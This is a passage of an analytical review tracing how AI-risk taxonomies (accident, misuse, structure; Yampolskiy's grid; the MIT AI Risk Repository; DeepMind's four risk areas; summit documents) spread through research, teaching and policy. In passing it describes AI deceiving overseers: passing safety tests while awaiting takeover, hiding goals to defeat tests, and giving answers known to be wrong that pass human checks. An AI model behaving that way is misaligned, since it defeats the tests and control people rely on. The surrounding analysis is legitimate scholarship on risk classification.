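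A work's subject probably affects its citation count more than its age does. The five most cited works in the 2025 table are all about language models, ChatGPT or generative AI, and two of them were published as recently as 2024. Anyone who studies chatbots has a reason to cite a list of the harms chatbots can do, but far fewer people need a paper that covers risks from computer viruses to superintelligence and predates ChatGPT by seven years.

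The table covers only works in the database, so it has no citation counts for Bostrom, Barrett and Baum, Sotala, Turchin and Denkenberger, or Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article. It therefore can't show whether researchers cite Yampolskiy more often than that article. Seven reports in the database, by companies and other organisations, also have no count because Google Scholar did not index them.

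### How Yampolskiy's grid became the Causal Taxonomy

The reviewers who compiled the citation table also used Yampolskiy's grid. By 2024 they had collected 777 risks from 43 documents, and the version of *The AI risk repository* that *Patterns* published in 2026 has 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The reviewers wanted to sort all of these consistently, but some documents explained how, when or why a risk arises, while others listed particular harms, such as leaks of personal data. No single scheme suited both kinds of document, so the reviewers built a Causal Taxonomy for the origins of a risk and a Domain Taxonomy for the type of harm.

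The reviewers built both by best-fit framework synthesis, a method for organising a large literature quickly. Reviewers using this method choose an existing framework and assign each item in their material to one of its categories. They look for common themes among the items that don't fit, revise the categories, and repeat the process until the categories stop changing. This is faster than deriving categories from the material alone, but the reviewers acknowledge that the first framework influences how they see everything else. They tried to limit this effect by categorising each risk as it was worded in its source, without guessing at the intended meaning.

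The Causal Taxonomy started from Yampolskiy's 2016 scheme, partly because it was highly cited. The paper presenting the taxonomy also gives two examples of newer frameworks that deal with causes, both from 2023: *TASRA*, a taxonomy of societal-scale risks by Critch and Russell, and an article on the risks of high-level AI by Kilian and two colleagues. A preference for highly cited schemes favours older papers, whatever their quality, because they have had more time to gather citations.

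The reviewers had to split Yampolskiy's four causes into their components before they could code anything. For example, "on purpose" means both that the cause lies outside the AI system and that somebody intended the result. They recorded these separately and kept his division into before and after deployment. Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so they took it to mean the point at which end users, rather than only developers, are using the product.

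| Yampolskiy's cause | How the reviewers first coded it | Closest place in the finished taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | External, intentional | Human, intentional |
| By mistake | External, unintentional | Human or AI, unintentional |
| Environment | External, environmental | Other |
| Independently | Internal, unintentional | AI, intentional or unintentional |

Three rounds of revision followed. In the first, three coders found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be parts of a cause. They had been recording who or what acted, so they replaced "cause" with "actor". They also moved "environmental" from intent to actor, because they had been using it to mean that nobody had acted. They wanted a separate place for actors that were neither human nor AI, and mentioned a paper that discussed aliens. That may well have been Yampolskiy's own paper, since it includes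 a signal from extraterrestrials.

In the second round, two coders reduced each question to two main answers and an "other", since nearly all clearly described risks were attributed to either a human or an AI and fell either before or after deployment. In the third, four experts and potential users commented. One objected that "actor" blurs the difference between AI agents and AI tools, since a gun that someone uses to kill is not an actor. The reviewers changed the word to "entity" and wrote a fuller definition of intent. The finished taxonomy classifies each risk by which entity caused it, whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it came before or after deployment.

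The finished scheme drops Yampolskiy's "Environment" column and puts cosmic rays and alien signals under "other", together with every risk whose source was unclear. It also replaces the distinction between dangers inside and outside the machine with one between AI and human decisions. It improves on the first coding in one respect, because it can record that an AI intended harm even though its makers did not. The first coding labelled everything in the "Independently" column unintentional, including an AI that passes its safety tests while it waits to take over.

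### Where misuse, accidents and structure fall in the new taxonomy

The reviewers could apply the Causal Taxonomy to 1,480 of the 1,725 risks. The most common combination, at 18 per cent, is a human intentionally causing harm after deployment. An AI unintentionally causing harm after deployment is second, at 14 per cent. In the 2024 version, the AI combination was first, at 18 per cent, and the human one second, at 17 per cent. These two combinations look very much like misuse and accident, and the types of harm in each support that reading. Three-quarters of the entries on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm describe a human who acts intentionally. Nearly two-thirds of those on unfair discrimination, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe also treat as accidental, describe an AI system and an unintended result.

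The match is incomplete. In the taxonomy, "intentional" means only that somebody expected the outcome. An employer who replaces workers with software expects them to lose their jobs but is not misusing anything. The category of accident is also wider than the second combination, because it includes human errors in design and faults that arise before deployment. Unintentional risks of every kind make up 35 per cent of the total.

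The two schemes also differ on AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes. The Repository classes about half of its entries on this risk as intentional harm by an AI. The 2019 definition counts such cases as accidents, as it would a self-driving car misreading the road. The Repository's distinction is useful for deciding what to do about the risk, because an AI that hides its goals will try to defeat the tests that would expose an ordinary fault.

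These percentages are shares of the entries in other people's lists, not measures of how probable or serious a risk is. A document that divides misuse into ten types contributes ten entries. One person coded each risk, though the team discussed cases where that seemed useful. Any taxonomy that sorts risks by who acted and whether they meant it will also have categories that resemble misuse and accident. The figures are therefore evidence that writers on AI risk often describe such cases, but not that accident and misuse are the best categories.

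Structural risk has no obvious place in the Causal Taxonomy, as the coding of entries under the heading "competitive dynamics" shows. These entries cover companies that cut corners on safety to stay ahead and states that enter an arms race. The coders attributed 65 per cent of them to humans, 10 per cent to AI and 25 per cent to other or unclear sources. They classed 40 per cent as intentional and 45 per cent as unintentional. The entries on concentration of power are split about evenly between intentional, unintentional and unspecified.

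One would expect this from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument. A company that rushes its safety tests because its rivals do intends to launch early but doesn't intend a disaster, so neither "intentional" nor "unintentional" describes the risk well. The evidence is thin, however, because competitive dynamics accounts for only about one per cent of all the risks, and its percentages would change noticeably if the coder had classified a few of them differently. The reviewers also admit that many risks come from interactions between human decisions and AI behaviour, and say that existing taxonomies seldom explain how.

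The reviewers added competition to the database's other taxonomy, which classifies types of harm. They based the first version on Weidinger and colleagues' *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), which has six areas, including misinformation and malicious uses. Like the reviewers' other starting framework, it had no place for competitive pressure. This was one of the most common themes that did not fit, along with technical failures and security weaknesses, so the reviewers added "race dynamics and competitive pressure" in the first revision and later shortened the name.

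Even so, only 21 per cent of the documents mention competitive dynamics, compared with 60 per cent for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm and 56 per cent for AI that lacks capability or robustness. A broader definition of structure would give a higher figure, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention monopoly and the replacement of workers, and more than 40 per cent of the documents discuss concentration of power or rising inequality. Academic lists of AI risk often include social effects that the 2019 article would call structural, but much less often include the competitive pressures it used to explain them.

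Bostrom may also have slightly influenced the Domain Taxonomy. One of the six areas in Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy is "Information Hazards", the title of his 2011 paper. It covers language models that leak private information or infer it correctly, which fits his definition of harm from true information. This match suggests that his term had entered the literature on language models, though it was used there for privacy problems, which are far from his entry on superintelligence. The Repository's own version renamed the area, first to "Information & Security" and then to "Privacy & security".

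### Which works the review left out

Only four of the 74 documents date from before 2019: Yampolskiy, Meek and colleagues, Everitt and colleagues, and a 2018 report by the insurer Allianz. The reviewers' search method partly explains this. In April 2024 they searched the Scopus database and seven preprint servers for works on AI that contained "framework", "review" or a form of "taxonomy", together with "risk", "harm" or "hazard". They found 17,288 records, including those from later stages of the search, and stopped after screening 7,945 because a machine-learning tool indicated that few relevant works remained.

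The reviewers found Yampolskiy's paper by following citations to and from the works they had already selected, not through their database search. The search may have missed it because its title includes "taxonomy" but uses "dangerous" instead of one of the three required words for risk. His 2015 preprint predates all the selected works and could not have cited them, so at least one of the 21 papers from the database search must have cited it. Without that citation, the reviewers might have had to start from a different grid.

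The reviewers also excluded commentaries, editorials, theses and book chapters, because pilot searches suggested that these would add many records to screen but few relevant ones. This rule excludes Sotala's classification, which is a book chapter. It almost certainly excludes the Lawfare article too, as a commentary, though the reviewers don't mention the article. They did accept some work from outside academic publishing. Reports from companies and governments were eligible, and *The AI risk repository* includes web pages by IBM.

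Other criteria may explain two more absences. The reviewers wanted works mainly about risks from AI, and Bostrom's 2011 paper has a broader subject. They also excluded works on a single category of risk, which could apply to Barrett and Baum's model of one type of catastrophe. Turchin and Denkenberger's classification is missing too, although it appeared in a journal and covers dozens of scenarios. The reviewers don't explain why, and their criteria don't clearly rule it out.

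Because of these exclusions, the 2019 article could not have been among the works from which the reviewers picked the best starting point. Their choice of Yampolskiy's grid is good evidence that it is usable, since they could apply it to nearly 1,500 descriptions by other people, though they first had to change it in several places. The choice is not evidence that they would have preferred the grid to the accident–misuse–structure framing if they had considered both.

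### Tools, checklists and new research topics

Yampolskiy's categories have since spread further under MIT's name. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, applies the Repository's questions about entity, intent and timing to the incidents it records. Simon Mylius generates these classifications automatically. The database credits MIT for the taxonomy, and researchers who take the three questions from there will probably cite MIT as well. If many do, Yampolskiy's citation count will increasingly understate his influence. Such borrowing may have contributed to the slow growth in his citations since 2024, though citations of an ageing paper on a broad subject would probably have slowed anyway.

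The incident database also applies the categories to events that have already happened, whereas many of Yampolskiy's examples were hypothetical. Classifying these events requires deciding what somebody intended, often from a news report. Automatic classification makes it practical to label thousands of cases, but it provides no more evidence of a company's intentions than the journalist had.

The 2019 papers on distributed ledgers and decision-making algorithms used the earlier classifications as checklists well before the Repository existed. A list of fault types or stages suits this use because a reader can go through it one item at a time.

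Many newer frameworks contain the ideas in the 2019 article, but it is harder to tell where their authors found them. The coding in *The AI risk repository* allows a rough comparison:

| Work | Misuse | Technical failure or AI with its own goals | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| McLean and colleagues, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gipiškis and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
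| Maham and Küspert, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |

McLean and colleagues reviewed earlier research on AGI. The coders could not class any risk in the article as clearly intentional or clearly unintentional, so an accident–misuse split is hard to apply to it. The article does discuss developers who neglect safety to stay ahead of competitors. Research on AGI, the subject closest to that of the earlier classifications, thus addressed competition even where it did not address malicious use.

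*Risk sources and risk management measures in support of standards for general-purpose AI systems*, by Gipiškis and colleagues, covers 20 of the Repository's 24 types of harm, more than any other document. A list that long will include accident, misuse and structure even if its authors never read Zwetsloot and Dafoe. The overlap is more informative for Critch and Russell, because the coders found only four types of harm in their work: weapons and mass harm, lack of capability or robustness, competitive dynamics, and failures of governance. These correspond closely to misuse, accident and structure. But the Repository doesn't record where a work's categories came from, so Critch and Russell could have been influenced by Zwetsloot and Dafoe or could have seen the same problem independently.

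Maham and Küspert's *Governing General Purpose AI* comes closest to the three headings of the 2019 article, with "Unreliability, Misuse and Systemic Risks" in its subtitle. The coders found that it covers power concentration and loss of human autonomy but not competitive dynamics. Its third heading therefore seems to include AI's effects on society but not the rivalry between developers that Zwetsloot and Dafoe emphasised. Comparing only the headings would overstate how similar the two schemes are.

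Kilian's 2024 paper on structural risk is the clearest example of academic work developing the 2019 framing. Kilian treats accidents and misuse as the more immediate risks and looks for the social and technological changes behind them. He classifies types of structural risk and the forces that drive them, and proposes simulations to study how those forces interact, because small changes can build on one another in ways that are hard to predict. He also considers how policymakers could account for structure when they plan.

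The Repository's reviewers could start from Yampolskiy's existing categories. Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented structure as a perspective, so researchers who wanted to sort cases by type of structural risk had to invent most of the types themselves.

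## What did AI safety researchers take up?

AI safety researchers publish much of their work in forum posts, course materials and company reports rather than journals. The 2019 framing spread further in these sources than any earlier classification did. Students discussed its three terms, researchers argued over two of them, and Google DeepMind used "structural risks" as a heading in its safety plan. As the framing spread, the meaning of "structural" often changed from a way of looking at any risk to a category of risks that someone else should handle.

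### What students read

Dafoe brought the framing to safety researchers in a 2020 essay on AI governance. He wrote that many analyses of AI risk, including most of those about superintelligence, focus on misuse or accidents, and so on a person or group that could have averted the harm. He contrasted such harms with the effects of the combustion engine, including urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change, which are hard to blame on any one group's negligence or malice. He concluded that governing AI well requires all three "lenses".

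Dafoe's essay became a core reading in the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, which a Cambridge group ran online. It opened the week on governance. *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, an announcement from October 2021, reports about 150 participants and 25 facilitators in the latest cohort.

Richard Ngo, who designed the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, kept the essay in the 2022 edition. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) He added a note that he usually avoids the term "accident", because an AI that misbehaves "deliberately" is quite different from a standard accident. He still gave students a discussion question about how worried they were about "misuse vs structural vs accident risk". This wording presents the three as alternatives, so a student who had understood structure as a perspective on the other two would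 have found the question hard to answer.

The Lawfare article is not on that reading list. The evidence that the course ever assigned it is a comment on David Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a LessWrong post ("x-risk" means existential risk). The commenter had first met the term "structural risk" in the article and remembered it as part of the curriculum. The article may have been assigned in the separate governance track, an 11-week programme that *AI Governance Course* announced in 2021. Either way, many students probably learned the three terms from Dafoe's essay and never saw the article that introduced them.

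Ngo's readings made much less use of the earlier classifications. He assigned a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for its argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to seek power, not for the three failure modes. Sotala appears only as the compiler of a collection of outputs from the language model GPT-3. Yampolskiy, Barrett and Baum, and Turchin and Denkenberger do not appear, even among the optional readings.

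The course did have a week on how misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, where a pathway classification would have fitted well. Ngo instead assigned a 2012 paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up dramatically because AI improves itself, and Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes two ways AI could go wrong before any such explosion. Students therefore learned a few detailed scenarios rather than a way to classify risks. A single technical syllabus can't show that the whole field ignored the earlier classifications, but if later cohorts were of a similar size, this one introduced hundreds of people to the subject.

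The three terms do not seem to have become a permanent part of teaching either. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why we run our AI safety courses* names "two obvious categories of risk", misuse and malfunction. The summer 2026 reading group of MAIA, a student group at MIT, is organised around technical problems. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) begins with trends in AI capabilities and two forms of misalignment, then covers threat models, safety techniques and policy.

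### Clarke and Whittlestone on structure as a perspective

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* to clarify the term after noticing that people in forum discussions used it for different ideas. They drew much of their material from a talk by Zwetsloot. They took from the 2019 article the idea that structure is a perspective, and concluded that it is not sensible to ask what share of existential risk from AI is structural, because one can examine any risk for structural causes. In their view, it is better to ask how much those causes matter to a particular risk, and whether changing people's incentives would reduce that risk more than other measures.

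Clarke and Whittlestone still found two useful categories, which correspond to the two directions of influence in the 2019 article. The first, AI risks with structural causes, includes the Uber crash. By their account, engineers disabled an emergency brake because they feared it would make the car look overcautious next to its competitors. The category also includes mass misinformation that other people produce with language models researchers released to gain a reputation. Clarke and Whittlestone say the crash could also count as an accident and the misinformation as misuse.

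Their other category, "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI, covers harms in which AI need not be the immediate cause. For example, AI might speed up biotechnology, which someone might then use as a weapon. The nuclear deterrence case from the Lawfare article also belongs in this category.

In one of Clarke and Whittlestone's examples, competent organisations with no malicious intent hand more and more control to AI systems to avoid falling behind economically or militarily, and the systems gradually gain control of the future. Sotala had described almost the same thing in 2018 as the "gradual takeover", but Clarke and Whittlestone refer readers instead to Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which Ngo's students also read. The idea was thus well known among safety researchers by then, but through Christiano's version rather than Sotala's.

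Clarke later became less enthusiastic, writing in a comment under the same post that the structural concept now seemed to him mostly an "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". He wrote that when something goes wrong, the reason can be malice, incompetence or incentives, and is often a mixture of all three. One could call a case structural if it is "mostly" due to incentives, but he didn't think anyone knew what "mostly" meant.

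This criticism weakens the case for the category much more than the case for the perspective. Clarke advised keeping malice, incompetence and incentives all in mind, which is essentially what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked of policymakers. He no longer found the labels helpful but still accepted the point behind them. Someone new to the subject might need the structure label more than he did, because it is a reminder to look for incentives at all.

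### Does a negligent catastrophe count as an accident?

Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, objected to the older part of the framing, the distinction between accident and misuse. He believed that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change. He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly because much of the damage would fall on others. He wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of doing so for a large personal benefit.

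Krueger thought that neither "misuse" nor "accident" described researchers and companies who should have known better, and in some cases did. To him, "misuse" suggested a villain who gets exactly the result he wanted, while "accident" suggested that nobody could have known, which excuses these people. He therefore asked others to stop dividing AI risk into accidents and misuse without caveats. Sebastian Farquhar, another safety researcher, summarised the objection in the comments, writing that much of the danger may come from negligent but unintended events, which lie between the two terms.

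Krueger linked to Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a good primer, but he treated structure as a category when he claimed that most existential risk is structural. They thought claims of that kind made little sense if structure is a perspective.

The reply most relevant to his argument came from Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Shah pointed out that when people talk about a product, they often use "accident" in a way that assigns blame. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents, for example, and people blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that the structure was at fault rather than any particular person or company. He agreed that "accident" can sound blameless in other settings. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, gave a similar example from nuclear power. The report of President Carter's commission on "the Accident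 at Three Mile Island" assigned plenty of blame.

Krueger conceded that Shah had a good point, but raised the separate problem that people who hear "accident" may think developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

Shah seems right about the word "accident". A catastrophe caused by negligence also fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definitions of an accident. From their accident perspective, the question is whether an engineer could have been more cautious, and Dafoe's 2020 essay describes accidents as harms that developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented. Negligence is therefore a standard kind of accident in their scheme, and Krueger's objection on this point depends on connotations that many engineers don't attach to the word. The law has finer terms, and a comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*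 lists five grades: intent, a known side effect, recklessness (a known chance of harm), negligence (a chance one should have known about) and accident.

Krueger's objection to dividing all risks into two classes still stands, however, and he later added that this was his main complaint. The best example came from Byrnes, who had spent much of the thread defending "accident". He imagined a war in which each country's generals order their AI to win and humanity dies in the crossfire. This wasn't an accident in his sense, because the systems did what their operators asked, and he didn't want to call it misuse, because neither side need have been a "bad actor". Byrnes agreed that accident versus misuse is a poor dichotomy for existential risk. His example is close to the railway timetables of 1914, and redefining "accident" as unintended behaviour would not make it fit either class.

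Byrnes also said that safety researchers keep using the distinction because newcomers tend to assume that anyone who talks about AI killing everybody means that somebody wants it to happen. He found it hard to persuade them otherwise. Krueger accepted that separating accidents from abuse, as Amodei and colleagues did in 2016, was probably a useful simplification. The distinction seems useful as a first correction to a common misunderstanding, but inadequate as a complete list of risks.

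### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Two years after this exchange, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers only severe harm, meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. It divides the risks into four areas by what drives them, because different drivers need different countermeasures.

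| Area | How the harm happens | Main driver | In the strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to do harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Yes |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary | Yes |
| Mistakes | The AI does harm without realising it | The real world is complex | No |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no single one is at fault | Incentives, culture and similar factors | No |

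The paper's definition of structural risk closely follows the 2019 counterfactual test. It covers harms that nobody could have prevented by changing only one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The last two conditions extend the test from people to AI systems. Dafoe is one of the paper's 30 authors, so the idea could have come directly from him. Three other authors, Shah, Farquhar and Scott Emmons, had commented under Krueger's post. Emmons had asked where the term "structural" came from, and another reader had answered by quoting the Lawfare article.

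Shah and colleagues split the old category of accidents into mistakes and misalignment, the same distinction Ngo had drawn in his note to students. An AI that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. It would be misalignment if an AI gave answers that it knew were wrong but that passed human checks. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to include a bias that the system has learned as a kind of instinct.

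Shah and colleagues also define misuse more narrowly than Zwetsloot and Dafoe, since the user has to act against the developer's intent. This leaves no obvious place for a developer who builds a dangerous AI on purpose, which Yampolskiy considered the most important problem. The harm isn't misuse, misalignment or a mistake, because the developer intended it, and it isn't structural if stopping that one developer would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues say that their areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, so this gap doesn't contradict their account. A company planning its own safety work understandably assumes its own good intentions, but a government could not assume the same of every developer.

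The strategy covers only misuse and misalignment. It excludes mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, should work about as well on them as it does on human mistakes, which very rarely cause severe harm. This comparison may be too reassuring, since many copies of one AI could make the same mistake at once. The strategy also excludes structural risks because they are a much bigger category, often need a separate solution for each case, and may require new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone.

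The reason for excluding structural risks is fair, and the 2019 article made the same point about single companies. Shah and colleagues add that technical work can still help, because a regulator can require models to meet a standard only if developers know how to train them to meet it. They also warn against a "race to the bottom on safety" and hope for wider agreement on good practice. Besides structural risks, they postpone new risks from superintelligence, the main subject of several earlier classifications, and plan instead for AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults in a wide range of non-physical tasks.

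Google DeepMind could put structure out of scope only by treating it as a category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used it as a perspective for finding the causes of accidents and misuse, so for them it would also apply to the two areas that Google DeepMind kept. If competition led a company to shorten its tests for misalignment, the resulting harm would be misalignment by the 2025 definition and would also have a structural cause. Treating structure as a separate area that belongs to governments makes it easy to plan the tests without asking who might be under pressure to shorten them. Google DeepMind's is the most prominent use of the term in a laboratory's safety plan, but it gives the term a much smaller role than Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted.

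### Sotala's scenarios and the newer forum lists

Of the earlier classifications, Sotala's had the best chance of reaching safety researchers through forums, because he summarised it there himself. The readers who commented liked it. One thought explicit scenarios would help people notice when they were in a similar situation. Another realised that general work on society's weaknesses, such as its exposure to pandemics, might also reduce the damage a hostile AI could do, but wasn't sure how much more valuable that made such work.

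A third commenter imagined that general intelligence had arrived, with a 90 per cent chance that an AI would gain a decisive advantage and a 10 per cent chance that it would gain only a major one, and asked how to use the 10 per cent of safety resources meant for the second case. Sotala assumed that there were useful measures but found it hard to name any, because so much depended on the state of society and technology at the time. He suggested that regulation might help if many companies were running their daily business with early forms of AGI. His scheme had persuaded readers that there were more ways to fail than they had thought, but it gave them little guidance on what to do.

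The commenter used an abbreviation of Sotala's new term, "major strategic advantage", which is a small case of adoption. Sotala also brought the term into the discussion of *AGI Safety from First Principles*, the 2020 series by Ngo from which the course assigned several parts. He quoted his chapter's argument that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to take over the world, and said that he, at least, had discussed such cases. Because Sotala was pointing to his own work, this is weak evidence that others had taken it up, and may even be evidence that they had overlooked it.

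Safety researchers in these years tended to write new classifications rather than adopt existing ones. Clarke (2022) called *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* a "quick attempt" and said he didn't consider it fully satisfying. He began with misaligned AI that seeks power, which he described as the scenario people remember from *Superintelligence*. He then covered other ways AI could ruin humanity's prospects. AI could help someone develop a technology that causes extinction, or leave humanity stuck in a poor state, for example under a stable totalitarian regime. It could also make other disasters harder to avoid by provoking conflict or making reliable information harder to find.

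Clarke sorts risks by the part AI plays in the final disaster, not by who is to blame. He counts a nuclear war that AI made more likely as a source of existential risk if civilisation never recovers, and only as a contributing factor if it does. The deterrence risk discussed in the Lawfare article could therefore fall under either heading. He also lists "value erosion", Dafoe's name for competition that gradually forces people to give up things they value. So his classification covers competition, as the 2019 framing does, though it isn't organised by accident, misuse and structure.

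Readers of such posts compared them mainly with other forum posts. In the comments on *My model of how different AI risks fit together*, one reader mentioned Clarke's classification and another mentioned an older list by Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo. That list, *The Main Sources of AI Risk*, explains that it was compiled because so many causes are hard to keep in mind. Turchin and Denkenberger had tried to solve much the same problem with their 80 cells. A third commenter asked how the new model related to existing classifications and what advantage it had over them, and guessed that one advantage was simplicity.

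## Which categories reached governments and international bodies?

Misuse appears in the British government's papers on AI risk, the joint declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and the international scientific report that followed, usually alongside some version of accident. None of them has a separate heading for structure. The British papers and the scientific report discuss competitive pressure, the main idea behind the 2019 article, but they describe it as something that makes other risks worse.

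The documents differ in official status. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) contains advice to US policymakers from a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An article published in or after August 2022 by HSToday, a homeland security website, has a disclaimer that suggests its writers worked for US intelligence bodies, but the article does not express official policy. Neither does *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper on general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day. It was a background document for the summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the only one of these texts that governments endorsed.

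The summit also led to a series of scientific reports. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with feedback from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The governments that supported the report do not necessarily agree with it.

| Document | Main categories | Source credited for them | Match with the 2019 framing |
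|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Toner, 2021 | Failures of robustness, specification and assurance | DeepMind's safety team | Covers accidents; does not cite the 2019 article |
| HSToday, 2022 or later | Misuse or accidents; structural risks; misaligned objectives | The 2019 article, for examples of structural risk | Cited, with the categories rearranged |
| *Frontier AI*, 2023 | Societal harms; misuse; loss of control | None beside the list of headings | Misuse matches; the other two differ |
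| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Intentional misuse; unintended issues of control | None; it has no references | Close to misuse and accident; no structure |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Misuse; malfunctions; systemic risks | None where they introduce the categories | Misuse matches; the other two overlap |

### Accidents and their causes in the CSET brief

Arnold and Toner begin with the familiar split between misuse and accidents. They write that many people worry about intentional misuse, such as attacks with swarms of drones, but that accidental disasters are also urgent. They divide accidents into three types. In a failure of robustness, unusual inputs make the system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator wanted. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while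 it runs.

They illustrate these with invented but plausible scenarios. In one, managers tell a chip factory's software to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The software overheats the lithography machines, each worth over $100 million, which stops chip production and leaves the packaging line with no work to interrupt. Bostrom called this kind of failure perverse instantiation, and a policymaker in 2021 could easily imagine it happening in a chip factory.

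Accidents and misuse are hard to separate in another scenario, where insurgents steal the code of an American targeting system and paint school buses with patterns that it identifies as enemy vehicles. Analysts then order strikes that kill 140 children. Arnold and Toner count this as a failure of robustness. The accident and misuse perspectives in the 2019 article would both apply, because the air force hit the buses by mistake and the insurgents planned for that to happen.

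The brief also covers structure, without using the term. Arnold and Toner list five factors that make accidents more likely or more severe, and the first is competitive pressure. Companies, militaries and governments may cut corners on testing and training if they fear falling behind. Their example is the 737 MAX, an aircraft without machine learning that Boeing rushed to develop to compete with Airbus. Two of the planes crashed, killing hundreds of people. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to think about structure in this way, with the crashes still seen as accidents and competition as one of their causes.

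However, none of the brief's 54 endnotes cites the 2019 article. One note on competitive pressure quotes Robert Work, a former defence official, from an article by the analyst Paul Scharre. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had also quoted Work, so the shared idea may have come from a shared source. The notes do not cite any of the earlier classifications either. Yampolskiy's name appears only because he submitted three of the cases in the AI Incident Database. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does appear, as support for the claim that AI systems are fragile.

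Arnold and Toner recommend sharing information about accidents and near misses, funding safety research, developing standards and tests, and cooperating across borders. None of the four is aimed directly at competitive pressure. A common standard could reduce that pressure if every competitor had to comply, but Arnold and Toner recommend standards mainly so that people can agree on what safe AI is and test for it.

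### The categories of the 2023 summit

*Frontier AI* has three headings, but another summit paper, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), concentrates on misuse and loss of control. It acknowledges wider societal risks but notes that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and other forums were already working on other harms from AI. The narrower focus may therefore reflect which body was responsible for which problem as much as any theory of how AI causes harm.

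The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published days before the summit, adds societal harms to misuse and loss of control. The government's consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, lists societal harms, misuse risks and "autonomy risks". The last category seems to replace loss of control, but in the 2026 Report, risks to autonomy are risks to human autonomy.

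*Frontier AI* lists a polluted information environment, job losses and bias among its societal harms. Several of its societal harms would be accidents under the 2019 definition, such as a chatbot suggesting a toxic substance as medicine. The government says that a biased model can count as an alignment problem, since it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The paper also classifies false information by intent, placing deliberate disinformation under misuse and unintentional misinformation under societal harms.

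Loss of control combines all three of the 2019 categories. The government describes two ways it could happen. In the first, people hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or because competitors use it, until taking control back is too difficult. This is a structural process, much like Sotala's gradual takeover. In the second, AI systems actively seek influence. They might do so because a bad actor told them to, which is misuse, or because they have goals that nobody intended, which is an accident. The heading therefore identifies an outcome without specifying its cause. This suits an official who wants to know what could go wrong, but is less helpful for deciding whom to regulate.

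*Frontier AI* discusses competition before the three headings, as one of the "cross-cutting risk factors" that could worsen many risks. The government compares unsafe AI to carbon emissions, because the developer bears only part of the harm. Developers may keep lowering their safety standards to compete, and even one that wants strict standards may be afraid to commit to them alone. The discussion applies to every type of harm, so it is closer to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of a structural perspective than a separate "structural risks" heading would have been.

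The much shorter Bletchley Declaration warns of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". These categories are close to the older ones of misuse and accident, except that accidents also include unintended harm that does not involve a problem of control. The declaration mentions fairness, privacy and accountability as wider concerns but does not include competition between developers or states. It gives no reason for this omission, though a passage on dangerous rivalry would presumably have been hard to negotiate because the United States and China were both parties. The governments left each country free to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws rather than trying to agree on one international scheme.

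The phrase closely resembles the "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents" that Open Philanthropy had warned of about eight years earlier. It does not include "structure", the one term that Zwetsloot and Dafoe contributed, so it is not evidence that their article had any effect.

### The International AI Safety Report 2026

Bengio and colleagues come closest to the three-part scheme of 2019. They give misuse about as much space as the other two categories combined.

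| Category | Definition | Topics | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI systems to cause harm | Criminal content; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | 26 |
| Malfunctions | AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways | Reliability; loss of control | 13 |
| Systemic risks | Harm arises from widespread deployment across society and the economy | Labour markets; human autonomy | 12 |

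They say that the categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and how they sort topics supports this. They put the section on influence and manipulation under malicious use, but it also covers people who come to depend on AI without anyone planning it.

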